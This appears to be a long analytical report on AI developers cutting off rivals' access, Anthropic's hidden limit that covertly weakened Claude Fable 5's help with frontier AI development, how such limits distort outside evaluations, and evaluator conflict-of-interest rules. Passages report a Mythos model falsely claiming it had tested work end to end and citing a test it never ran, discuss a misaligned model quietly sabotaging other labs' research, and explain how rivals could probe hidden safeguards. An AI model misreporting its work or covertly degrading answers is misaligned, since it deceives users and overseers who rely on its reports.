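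In the same week as the xAI cutoff, Anthropic blocked OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, from running on ordinary Claude subscriptions. OpenCode had been presenting itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic said that such tools caused faults it couldn't diagnose. Users suspected that the reason was money, since a $200 monthly subscription could pay for work that would cost over $1,000 through the API. OpenCode's users could still use Claude at the API price, so the block mainly took away a discount rather than access to the model. Anthropic's filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and it later reversed those bans.

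Google's limit on Meta is a doubtful case of exclusion. Reuters' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta asked for more computing capacity than Google could provide. The shortage disrupted some of Meta's internal AI projects, but it also affected several other Google customers, which suggests that Google wasn't singling out a rival. Kaplan's second reason for cutting Windsurf's supply was also a shortage. An outsider can test such a claim by checking whether customers who don't compete with the supplier had their supply cut too.

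In Meta's own clearest exclusion, rivals lost a route to their users rather than access to a Meta model. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI providers have already used their control over access*, an article that names ChatGPT as its writer, says that Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms in a way that shut out other companies' general-purpose assistants, and that the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in for the time being.

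Some companies have restricted their own use of competitors' models. Huxiu reports that Google barred most of its employees from using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for security reasons, though they could apply for exceptions. In June 2026 The Information described internal Meta documents that limited the use of Claude and Codex in building AI models. Huxiu interprets the Meta rule as an attempt to avoid disputes over rivals' terms by keeping their models' outputs out of Meta's development work. If so, the contract clauses have some effect on large, identifiable companies even when nobody enforces them.

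### Cursor and SpaceX

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the editor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company was not confident that SpaceX would keep to the terms of service, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, Musk testified that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok and that this was normal in the industry.

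OpenAI set the shutoff for 12 November, saying this gave the longest notice its contract allowed. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In the meantime, OpenAI would not provide new models, including the forthcoming Astra. Programmers could still use existing models in Cursor with their own API keys.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", but Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that Truell also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure.

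Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which xAI's parent, SpaceX, now owned. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier decisions. It had cut Windsurf's supply because a rival might buy the company, and it had cut off xAI's staff seven months earlier. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, but IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) plausibly suggests that it didn't want to damage its relationship with SpaceX, from which it rents computing power. State of AI adds that Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, so leaving would have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue.

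OpenAI extended the deadline in November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams. SpaceX was as much a rival in December as in August, so OpenAI evidently decided that it could supply a rival under the right conditions.

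### What a developer has to decide

A developer that wants to stop a rival from building with its model must decide how much of the rival to cut off. Barring the whole company is easiest to enforce, because the developer can usually identify a corporate account but can't see which project an engineer is working on. But a company-wide ban also shuts out safety testers and people who don't work on the competing product. Google and Meta have both written internal rules that treat teams or kinds of work differently, so a large customer can evidently make such distinctions. The developer would have to trust the customer to follow them, which OpenAI said it couldn't do with SpaceX.

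The decision is harder when the customer resells the model, because most of the people affected aren't competitors. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, let alone the programmers who used it. Letting programmers use their own API keys, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, keeps the model available to them and gives the model's developer a direct contract with each user. IDC thinks this could make misuse easier to trace. But the model's answers still appear inside the rival's editor, so the developer also needs to know whether the editor's owner can store them.

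To cut off only some of a rival's uses, a developer needs a way to tell them apart. Programming and testing may go through the same API, but they look different in practice. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, which the rival could show to the developer or a third party in advance. A separate account for testing, with named staff, would have let Anthropic stop the programming and allow the comparisons to continue.

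Giving notice is risky for the developer, because a rival that knows it will lose access in 76 days can spend that time collecting the model's answers. xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude's outputs for months before Anthropic stopped it. OpenAI limited this risk by withholding its new models during the notice period. Little or no notice is easier to justify when the developer has evidence of copying. Anthropic had not publicly accused Windsurf of copying, and the short notice hurt Windsurf's users. Customers can't count on regulation to give them more time. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those a provider drops.

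Sudden cutoffs are also bad for safety testing. A company comparing its next model with a rival's will do much of that work just before release, as OpenAI was doing in the summer of 2025. If it loses access halfway through, it will probably release the model without finishing the comparison rather than delay. Tom's Guide thought OpenAI had likely finished its early comparisons before it lost access, in which case the cutoff did little harm to GPT-5.

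### Reasons to refuse a rival

Kaplan's remark expresses the simplest reason for cutting off a competitor. A company that sells its best coding model to a rival's engineers helps them build the product that will take its customers. While computing power is scarce, selling to the rival also leaves less for other customers.

Preventing copying is a better reason to cut off a competitor, at least where the public might share the developer's concern. IDC observes that a coding editor produces a large stream of answers focused on writing, debugging and reviewing code, and that the risk of copying is greatest when the editor's owner also has a competing model. The evidence about distillation suggests that training on such answers can save a rival a good deal of time. If The Information's report about xAI is accurate, this risk was real.

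According to the same report, xAI's engineers kept using Claude by unofficial means after January, which casts doubt on how well cutoffs work. Wu's message suggests that even an effective cutoff can encourage a rival to build the missing product sooner.

The developers' inconsistency doesn't refute these reasons, but it makes them less persuasive as statements of principle. Anthropic supplied Cursor under SpaceX, and OpenAI left its API open to Anthropic while the two competed fiercely. Each seems to have weighed the risk of helping a rival against the benefits of the relationship. That is ordinary business, whether or not it is legal, but a developer that decides this way shouldn't call the result a safety measure.

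### Reasons to let rivals compare

People who buy or regulate AI models need to know how the models compare, and a rival's engineers are well placed to find out. They know where models tend to fail, have the computing power to run large tests, and have a strong incentive to find a competitor's faults. They also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults, but readers can allow for that if the rival publishes its questions and method, because others can then repeat the test.

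Most comparisons of this kind stay private, however, and OpenAI didn't run its tests on Claude to inform the public. The public would benefit indirectly if OpenAI found that Claude responded better to someone in danger of self-harm and improved GPT-5 as a result. Anthropic would lose very little from that, but it would lose more if OpenAI used the coding comparisons to find where Claude Code was ahead and catch up.

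This is a reason to treat the two kinds of comparison differently, although Nulty's promise covered both. Independent evaluators can compare models on coding, and many already do, but only a model's developer can change how it behaves towards someone in distress. Answers to safety prompts are also of little use for building a coding product. A developer that refuses a rival all other access therefore loses little by keeping access for safety comparisons open, provided that the rival doesn't use it to collect answers on other subjects.

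## The limits on AI development work in Claude Fable 5

Cutting off a named competitor doesn't stop other companies from doing the same work. Anthropic tried restricting the work itself when it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the public, on 9 June 2026. It set the model to give weaker help to anyone who seemed to be building a frontier language model, one near the limit of what current models can do, and did not plan to tell those users when this happened. Within two days it had dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction.

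### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives three examples of the targeted work: pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares enormous amounts of text and feeds it to a new model in the first stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which splits the job across many chips; and machine-learning accelerators, which are chips designed for this kind of computing. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

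None of the examples specifies a size. Code that splits a model across eight chips can look much like code that splits one across thousands, so the university group from the first section could plausibly have triggered the safeguard while training a small open model. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) raised a similar worry about ordinary businesses. He runs a small travel app and trained its search-ranking model himself, using techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. Ranking models aren't on Anthropic's list, but the list contains only examples, and Anthropic didn't define frontier development.

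Fable 5 visibly handed flagged questions about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It still answered flagged questions about AI development, but in a weakened form. The original passage, which Ready quotes, lists prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as methods Anthropic might use to weaken the model. Anthropic didn't say which methods it applied to which requests, or how much worse the answers would be.

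Prompt modification means changing the text that reaches the model. If a customer asks how to speed up a training run, the provider's system could add an instruction to keep the answer general. The customer would see only their own question and the reply.

A steering vector changes the model's internal state. As a model works, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Call one such list *h*. Researchers can compare these lists for two sets of examples, such as expert and clumsy answers to the same questions, and take the average difference, *v*. They then add a multiple of *v* while the model is running:

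$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength and direction of the change. A small change towards clumsiness might make the advice worse but leave the prose as fluent as before.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones untouched. In a common version called LoRA, the provider adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, to a large table of weights, *W*:

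$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *B* and *A* together might hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A provider could train this addition to make the model worse at writing training code, and attach it only to flagged requests.

Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of a 319-page document, and the limit weakened Fable 5 itself rather than switching users to another model. Some news reports got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 secretly sent requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic hadn't documented this. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) also described a quiet switch to Opus 4.8. The difference matters because outsiders could test Opus 4.8 separately, but they couldn't do the same with the weakened Fable 5 without knowing when they were using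 it.

### How many people it affected

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The current system card contains neither figure because Anthropic removed the passage in its 11 June revision.

Both numbers are small, but together they suggest that the limit affected a few customers heavily. If exactly 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic, and each sent an average amount, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have affected 3%. In either case, these organisations would have used the weakened model regularly.

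The estimate counts everyone the limit would affect, including real frontier developers and people the classifier mistook for them, so it also doesn't show how accurate the safeguard was. Anthropic later said that hidden safeguards had allowed it to launch with "very few false positives", but gave no number.

### Anthropic's two reasons

One reason for the limits was to enforce the competing-model clause. With the clause alone, a company that ignored it would get Fable 5's help while a rival that obeyed it went without. Anthropic wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

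This is a good argument against relying on the contract alone. But if honest rivals were already staying away, the safeguard's extra burden fell on rule-breakers and on people it flagged by mistake. The safeguard's targets also didn't exactly match the clause. They included accelerator design, though a start-up that designs chips and sells no AI models probably doesn't compete with Anthropic.

The other reason was safety. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equivalent protections, though it said it was uncertain how serious this risk was. The original passage also mentioned that recent models could speed up their own development.

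The safeguard was poorly suited to this second reason because it assessed the request but not the customer's own precautions. A laboratory with stricter safety rules than Anthropic's would have received the same weakened answers as one with none. Anthropic has no quick way to inspect a customer's safety practices, but it does vet organisations for access to Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

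How much the limit could slow a rival depends on how much Fable 5 would have helped. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's heavily redacted assessment put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times by November, and possibly as much as three. If that estimate is roughly right, access to a model of this kind now matters a good deal to anyone building another.

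### The objections

Several of the strongest complaints came from people who build open models or work on AI policy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Lambert, the open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". He considered the policy hostile to science and therefore to safety. Anthropic's rules are hard to apply to Lambert, because his published work helps outsiders understand how developers train models, but the models he has worked on are general-purpose and Anthropic could regard them as competitors.

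Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy now at the Foundation for American Innovation, objected mainly to the secrecy. He called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. He also thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. If he is right, a hidden limit could make it harder for a developer to win support for safety restrictions unrelated to rivals. The timing was also bad for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release.

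A visible limit would not have satisfied Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI. He pointed out that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, the frontier advances just as fast and Anthropic's lead grows. Anthropic's safety argument works only if it is safer for Anthropic to be ahead than for several developers to be level, and many people outside the company have no reason to take that on trust. But if another developer would release an equally powerful model with much weaker protections, slowing that developer could reduce the total risk, even though Anthropic profits from it.

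Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, said the limits would hold back medical research. He gave the example of a model that refuses to help with AI for cancer and becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. He seems to have been combining two safeguards, since Fable 5 also openly restricted some biology. Most medical AI involves no frontier language model, so the AI development limit should rarely have affected it, but a researcher whose work triggered the limit couldn't have known.

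Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable or Mythos to develop frontier models, even if some of those reasons were competitive, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake. Restricting this use is reasonable for the same reason that Kaplan thought it odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. But customers who pay full price for a model normally expect the seller not to make it worse on purpose without telling them.

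### The reversal

Anthropic backed down the day after the release. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June, Anthropic published a revised system card that described the new safeguard. The company removed a footnote about how the weakened models behaved, but kept a short account of the old method in the discussion of the model's welfare.

Anthropic now treated flagged requests about frontier development like those about hacking and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the request and the user saw a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocked the request by default and returned a refusal category. The customer could then resend the request to another model or arrange for Anthropic's servers to do so automatically. After the reversal, API customers often got no answer, instead of a weaker one, until they changed their software.

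An honest researcher who is moved to Opus 4.8 still has to work with a less capable model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, the scores were 29.3% and 13.4%. These tests don't specifically measure pretraining work, but they suggest that the loss is modest on familiar problems and large on the hardest ones.

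*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the limit. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner. Its spokesperson warned Fortune that users might now see more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

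### Whether hiding a limit makes it more accurate

Anthropic's reasoning is sound. Suppose a classifier catches the phrase "pretraining run" but misses "first-stage optimisation job". If users see a notice whenever they are caught, a determined rival will rephrase the request until the notice disappears. The developer then has to broaden the classifier to catch the rephrased versions, and it will catch more innocent requests too. Without a notice, the rival doesn't know which wording worked, so the developer can keep the classifier narrow. Anthropic wrote in the revised card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly, and would improve precision later. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", though he didn't single out the one for AI development.

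Hiding the limit was least effective against the rivals it was aimed at, because they could test the model systematically. A rival could describe the same training code in two ways, once as part of a frontier language model and once as part of a weather model, and compare how often the answers worked. If the limit cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, about 80 attempts with each description would give the rival a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference in a standard statistical test. For a fall from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 attempts with each. Anthropic had announced that the limit existed, so rivals knew to look for it. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily afford either experiment, whereas a student with one puzzling answer does not have the means to run them.

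A developer also has to consider how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden limit wrongly weakens the answer to one legitimate request in 100,000, while a visible limit wrongly flags ten. Each user who sees a notice loses ten minutes rewording the question or switching models, for a total of 100 minutes per 100,000 requests. A user who unknowingly receives weakened advice might lose two working days, or 960 minutes, looking for an error in their own code. The hidden limit would then waste nearly ten times as much time, despite making a tenth as many mistakes. The two limits would waste about the same amount of time if only one in ten weakened answers led to such a search and the rest did no harm.

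The developer also learns less from its mistakes when a limit is hidden. People complain when they get a notice by mistake, and the developer can learn from those complaints which requests to let through. With a hidden limit, a low number of reported errors would be little evidence of a low error rate. Anthropic's biology safeguards were visible from the start, so users could complain about them. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic later announced changes that it said substantially reduced the safeguards' false positives, though it doesn't credit user complaints for the improvement.

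A developer has options between a hidden narrow limit and a visible broad one. It could tell users at the end of each day which of their requests it had restricted, which would slow probing without misleading researchers for long. It could also count how often each account triggers the safeguard and investigate accounts that keep rewording the same request. Anthropic faced a choice between the hidden and visible limits partly because it wanted to release the model quickly.

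### What a hidden limit does to measurement

Suppose that a tester gives Fable 5 a set of AI research tasks to find out how dangerous or useful it is. Let *p* be its success rate with no limit, *r* its success rate when the limit applies, and *f* the share of tasks on which the limit applies. If the limited tasks are as hard as the others, the tester will measure, on average:

$$s = (1-f)\,p + f\,r$$

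If the model would normally succeed on 60% of tasks, and the limit applies to 30% of them and lowers success on those to 20%, the result is 48%. A model that succeeds on 48% of tasks with no limit gives the same result, and so does one that would normally succeed on 50%, with a limit that applies to 10% of tasks and lowers success on those to 30%. The tester knows only *s*, and can measure it more precisely by running more tasks, but this won't reveal *p*.

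The error usually makes the model look weaker than it is. That is a nuisance for a customer choosing a programming tool, but it could falsely reassure someone checking whether a model can speed up AI research enough to be dangerous, since a developer or a thief with the unrestricted version would have a more capable model than the test indicated.

An evaluator chosen by the developer can avoid the problem of hidden limits. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models with different amounts of safety training, and METR, after testing Mythos 5, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model's AI research ability. A university group with an ordinary API account gets the public model with its safeguards. Hidden limits therefore most hinder scrutiny by people the developer hasn't invited.

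METR itself still does research that a limit like this could affect. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If a hidden safeguard had weakened Fable 5 in some sessions, the estimate would have been too low, and the researchers would have had no record to explain why.

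The pilot suggests that Fable 5 helps with at least one kind of AI development. But it tested only one task, fine-tuning, which isn't among the three examples Anthropic gave. The comparison model was also older than the one that answers flagged requests, so the speed-up doesn't show how much a flagged user loses. In another METR evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these kinds of abilities are becoming harder to measure in public models. A secret restriction on them would make them even harder to measure.

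### What a visible limit does to measurement

Visible limits also cause trouble, but testers can count them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that most outside evaluators of Fable 5 used the API, where a flagged task came back without an answer. Evaluators could mark the task as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try it. Claude Code switched models automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

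Evaluators then had to choose what to measure. Some tried to score Fable 5 alone, which shows what the model can do. Others scored the whole service, including refusals and fallbacks, which is closer to what a customer gets. Both are legitimate, but a published score means little unless the evaluator states which was measured.

Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work on a computer's command line, show how large the effect can be. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its attempts it triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the flagged tasks had been typical, and switching models had done no harm, one would expect:

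$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

The real score was 2.6 points lower. The difference could be due to chance, or Opus 4.8 may do badly on the flagged tasks, or taking over half-finished work may have hurt its performance. Anthropic had both versions and could compare them. Outside evaluators couldn't run this check because they couldn't test Mythos 5.

Counting refusals doesn't make a test result reliable when a safeguard blocks most of the tasks. LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks, tested a later version of the model, Fable 5.1, which answered only seven of the 100 tasks in one set. The company could hardly compare it with other models, because it had so few answers and those seven tasks might have been easier or harder than the rest. But the refusals were visible, so LatchBio could warn its readers. If the safeguard had secretly weakened the model's answers instead,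 LatchBio would have had 100 answers and published a score that looked sound.

A hidden limit can also mask a fault in the model. One danger Anthropic assesses is that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, could quietly undermine research at other AI companies. If a researcher at such a company notices Claude doing oddly poor work on training code, they ought to treat it as a warning and report it. But a researcher who knows that Anthropic sometimes weakens the model on purpose would naturally dismiss the problem. Anthropic found that early prototypes of its safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. The version it launched apparently didn't cause the same distress, as Anthropic describes it, but the prototypes show that deliberate weakening can look like a malfunction.

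### Fable 5.2 and the sabotage allegations

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are again one model with different safeguards. Flagged hacking questions to Fable 5.2 usually go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions usually go to the newer Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves.

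Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 does not list AI development among the restricted subjects. It recommends the model for machine-learning work, including ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. This omission doesn't mean Anthropic has stopped limiting frontier development. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, contrasts the hidden limit of June with one that Anthropic disclosed in November. A customer who read only the product page would know about the restrictions on hacking and biology but not about the limit disclosed in November.

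A developer can limit a model while it runs, as Anthropic did in June, or leave an ability underdeveloped in training. A limit made in training applies to every user and every request, so no particular request would trigger a notice. Users can learn of it only if the developer describes it. A low score on a test of that ability would be correct for the public model, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of what the developer could build.

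By late November people were again accusing Claude of sabotaging users' work, an understandable suspicion after June. Anthropic denied that it trains Claude to do this. That denial, as Kowalski reports it, wouldn't rule out at least two of the three methods Anthropic named in June, prompt changes and steering vectors, because they act on the model while it runs, not during training. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it promised users that they would see the safeguard every time it acted.

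An ordinary fault in the model could also easily look like sabotage. Kowalski cites Anthropic's own system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of certain research tests. Anthropic had seen related behavior in Mythos 5 during internal use, when the model claimed to have tested work from end to end but hadn't, and once reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. Anthropic had no reason to hinder its own engineers, so these look like faults in the model.

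The 63% figure doesn't settle the matter, because a test of Mythos 5.2 may still be affected by limits on AI development. Mowshowitz notes that its safeguards are looser than Fable's mainly in biology and hacking. A user whose training run stops early can first check the logs for a refusal category or a fallback. If there is none, they can give the model equally long tasks that have nothing to do with AI. If it quits those just as often, it probably has a general weakness, but if it quits only when the work involves training other models, it's worth asking Anthropic about.

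## Screening researchers and evaluators for conflicts of interest

Limits on a public model mostly hinder people the developer hasn't invited, so its choice of whom to invite matters a lot. Developers usually ask whether an applicant has a conflict of interest, a phrase that covers two problems. The developer's secrets may leak if a tester has ties to a rival, while a tester's ties to the developer give the public less reason to believe a favourable result.

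A developer has a strong reason to check whether researchers and evaluators have ties to its rivals, because a leak would hurt it. It has much less reason to check for ties to itself, since a tester who favors it does it no harm unless someone notices. Customers and regulators care more about ties to the developer, but they seldom choose the tester.

### The ties that matter

| Tie | If it is to a rival | If it is to the developer |
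|---|---|---|
| Employment | The tester can use what they learn in their employer's next model | The tester is judging their own employer |
| Shares | The tester gains if the rival catches up | The tester loses money if a bad result lowers the share price |
| Funding | The funder may expect to see findings early | The evaluator may soften a report to keep its income |
| Paid consulting | Advice to the rival may draw on the developer's secrets | The tester may be checking work they advised on |
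| Expected job | The tester may soon take the secrets to the rival | The tester wants to impress a future employer |
| Own product or model | The evaluator may itself be the rival | The evaluator may need the developer as a customer or supplier |

Ties to a rival developer can also bias findings, because a tester who owns OpenAI shares might be glad to find faults in Claude. But Anthropic would have the evidence and the motive to rebut that tester's report. When a tester is too lenient with a developer, nobody with access to the evidence has much reason to object.

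An evaluator can have conflicts of interest through both its customers and its owners. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2024), Bansal and Maini examined the financial conflicts of private evaluators such as Scale AI and warned that these can bias results even when the evaluator acts in good faith. Scale published rankings of models while selling training data to companies that made them. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Meta's competitors Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale. Maini also had an interest in the matter because he worked at DatologyAI, another company that prepared training data.

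### What the written criteria cover

Anthropic published requirements for its independent evaluators in October 2026. It says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. This independence test concerns ties to the developer, so an evaluator with OpenAI shares could pass it while assessing Claude. Anthropic protects its secrets by other means, such as redaction.

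The word "depend" is hard to apply, as Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture as a whole would hardly depend on that money, but Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, is far smaller, and the people writing the reports might depend on it a great deal.

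Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment is at Accenture. She adds that Anthropic would prefer the evaluator's funding to come from governments or a pooled fund, but is paying directly because neither source exists yet.

On the day of that announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its conditions are that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern an embedded evaluator, have no "other significant commercial business" with it, and never make a reward depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. The letter refers to frontier AI companies in general, so a reader could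 also apply it to an evaluator that a rival owns.

The forum's longer standard, AEF-1, is weaker on rivals. Bak-Coleman notes that it bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but requires only disclosure when a competitor holds shares in the evaluator. If Anthropic controlled an evaluator of OpenAI, that alone wouldn't breach the rule on control. He compares this with the American heart associations' procedures for writing medical guidelines, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

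AEF-1 also covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or soon will. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, appears among the contributors to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period with little downside, because declaring an old job doesn't disqualify anyone. Excluding everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would do much more harm, because few people have the expertise.

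The programmes that give researchers cheap or free access do less screening for either conflict. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, Anthropic's supports work on safety and alignment, and Google offers credits and higher usage limits to academics who use Gemini. Their published conditions deal mainly with the applicant's affiliation, the topic and compliance with the ordinary terms, so they leave ties to rivals largely to the competing-model clause. The programmes also create a small tie to the developer, since a researcher who needs more credits has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A $1,000 credit is unlikely to sway a paper's findings, but a group whose research depends entirely on donated access should tell its readers.

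European law is stricter about research on large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain internal data to study risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be "independent from commercial interests". That phrase covers both conflicts, and on a strict reading it would exclude most commercial evaluators. A national regulator decides who qualifies. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it can't reject an applicant by declaring them conflicted. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. However, Article 40 covers platforms' data and doesn't give anyone a general right to test an AI model.

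The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models expects outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free of its control. It addresses evaluators' ties to rival developers indirectly, by requiring them to have suitable security and to agree to protect confidential information. A developer that signs the code may go without outside evaluators if it starts looking early enough and finds nobody qualified. Judging ties to rivals very strictly would make it easier for developers to claim this exception.

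Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audit is meant to check the developer, so an auditor's ties to the developer are the obvious conflict of interest. A developer worried about an auditor's work for rivals will probably also need a confidentiality agreement.

| Criteria | Ties to the developer | Ties to a rival |
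|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | No shares in it and no dependence on it | Outside the independence test |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | No ownership, governance, other significant business or payment for results | Arguably the same limits |
| AEF-1 | No control; current jobs disclosed | Shares and current jobs disclosed; control not expressly barred |
| Researcher access programmes | Little screening | Mostly left to the terms of service |
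| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Independence from commercial interests; funding disclosed | The same |
| EU code of practice | No dependence or control | Security and confidentiality |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent annual audit | Probably a matter for the audit contract |

### What METR discloses about itself

METR's statements about its position show how an evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still need its goodwill. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the embedded work it began in October, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. METR also takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI. Even so, it received about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

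METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies give it access to models and the tokens to run them. But METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records, which it can't buy elsewhere. Without that access, it would have only the products available to the public.

Developers have also had some control over what METR publishes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the resulting post. For one OpenAI evaluation, METR said it informally understood that the company would check for confidential information and not for unwelcome conclusions, and that it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone as a result. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions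 that relied on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the work as robust oversight.

METR had obtained better terms in an earlier project that included OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None could veto the public report, though each could remove its own non-public information. Until a company approved that information for publication, it could also withdraw without anyone announcing it.

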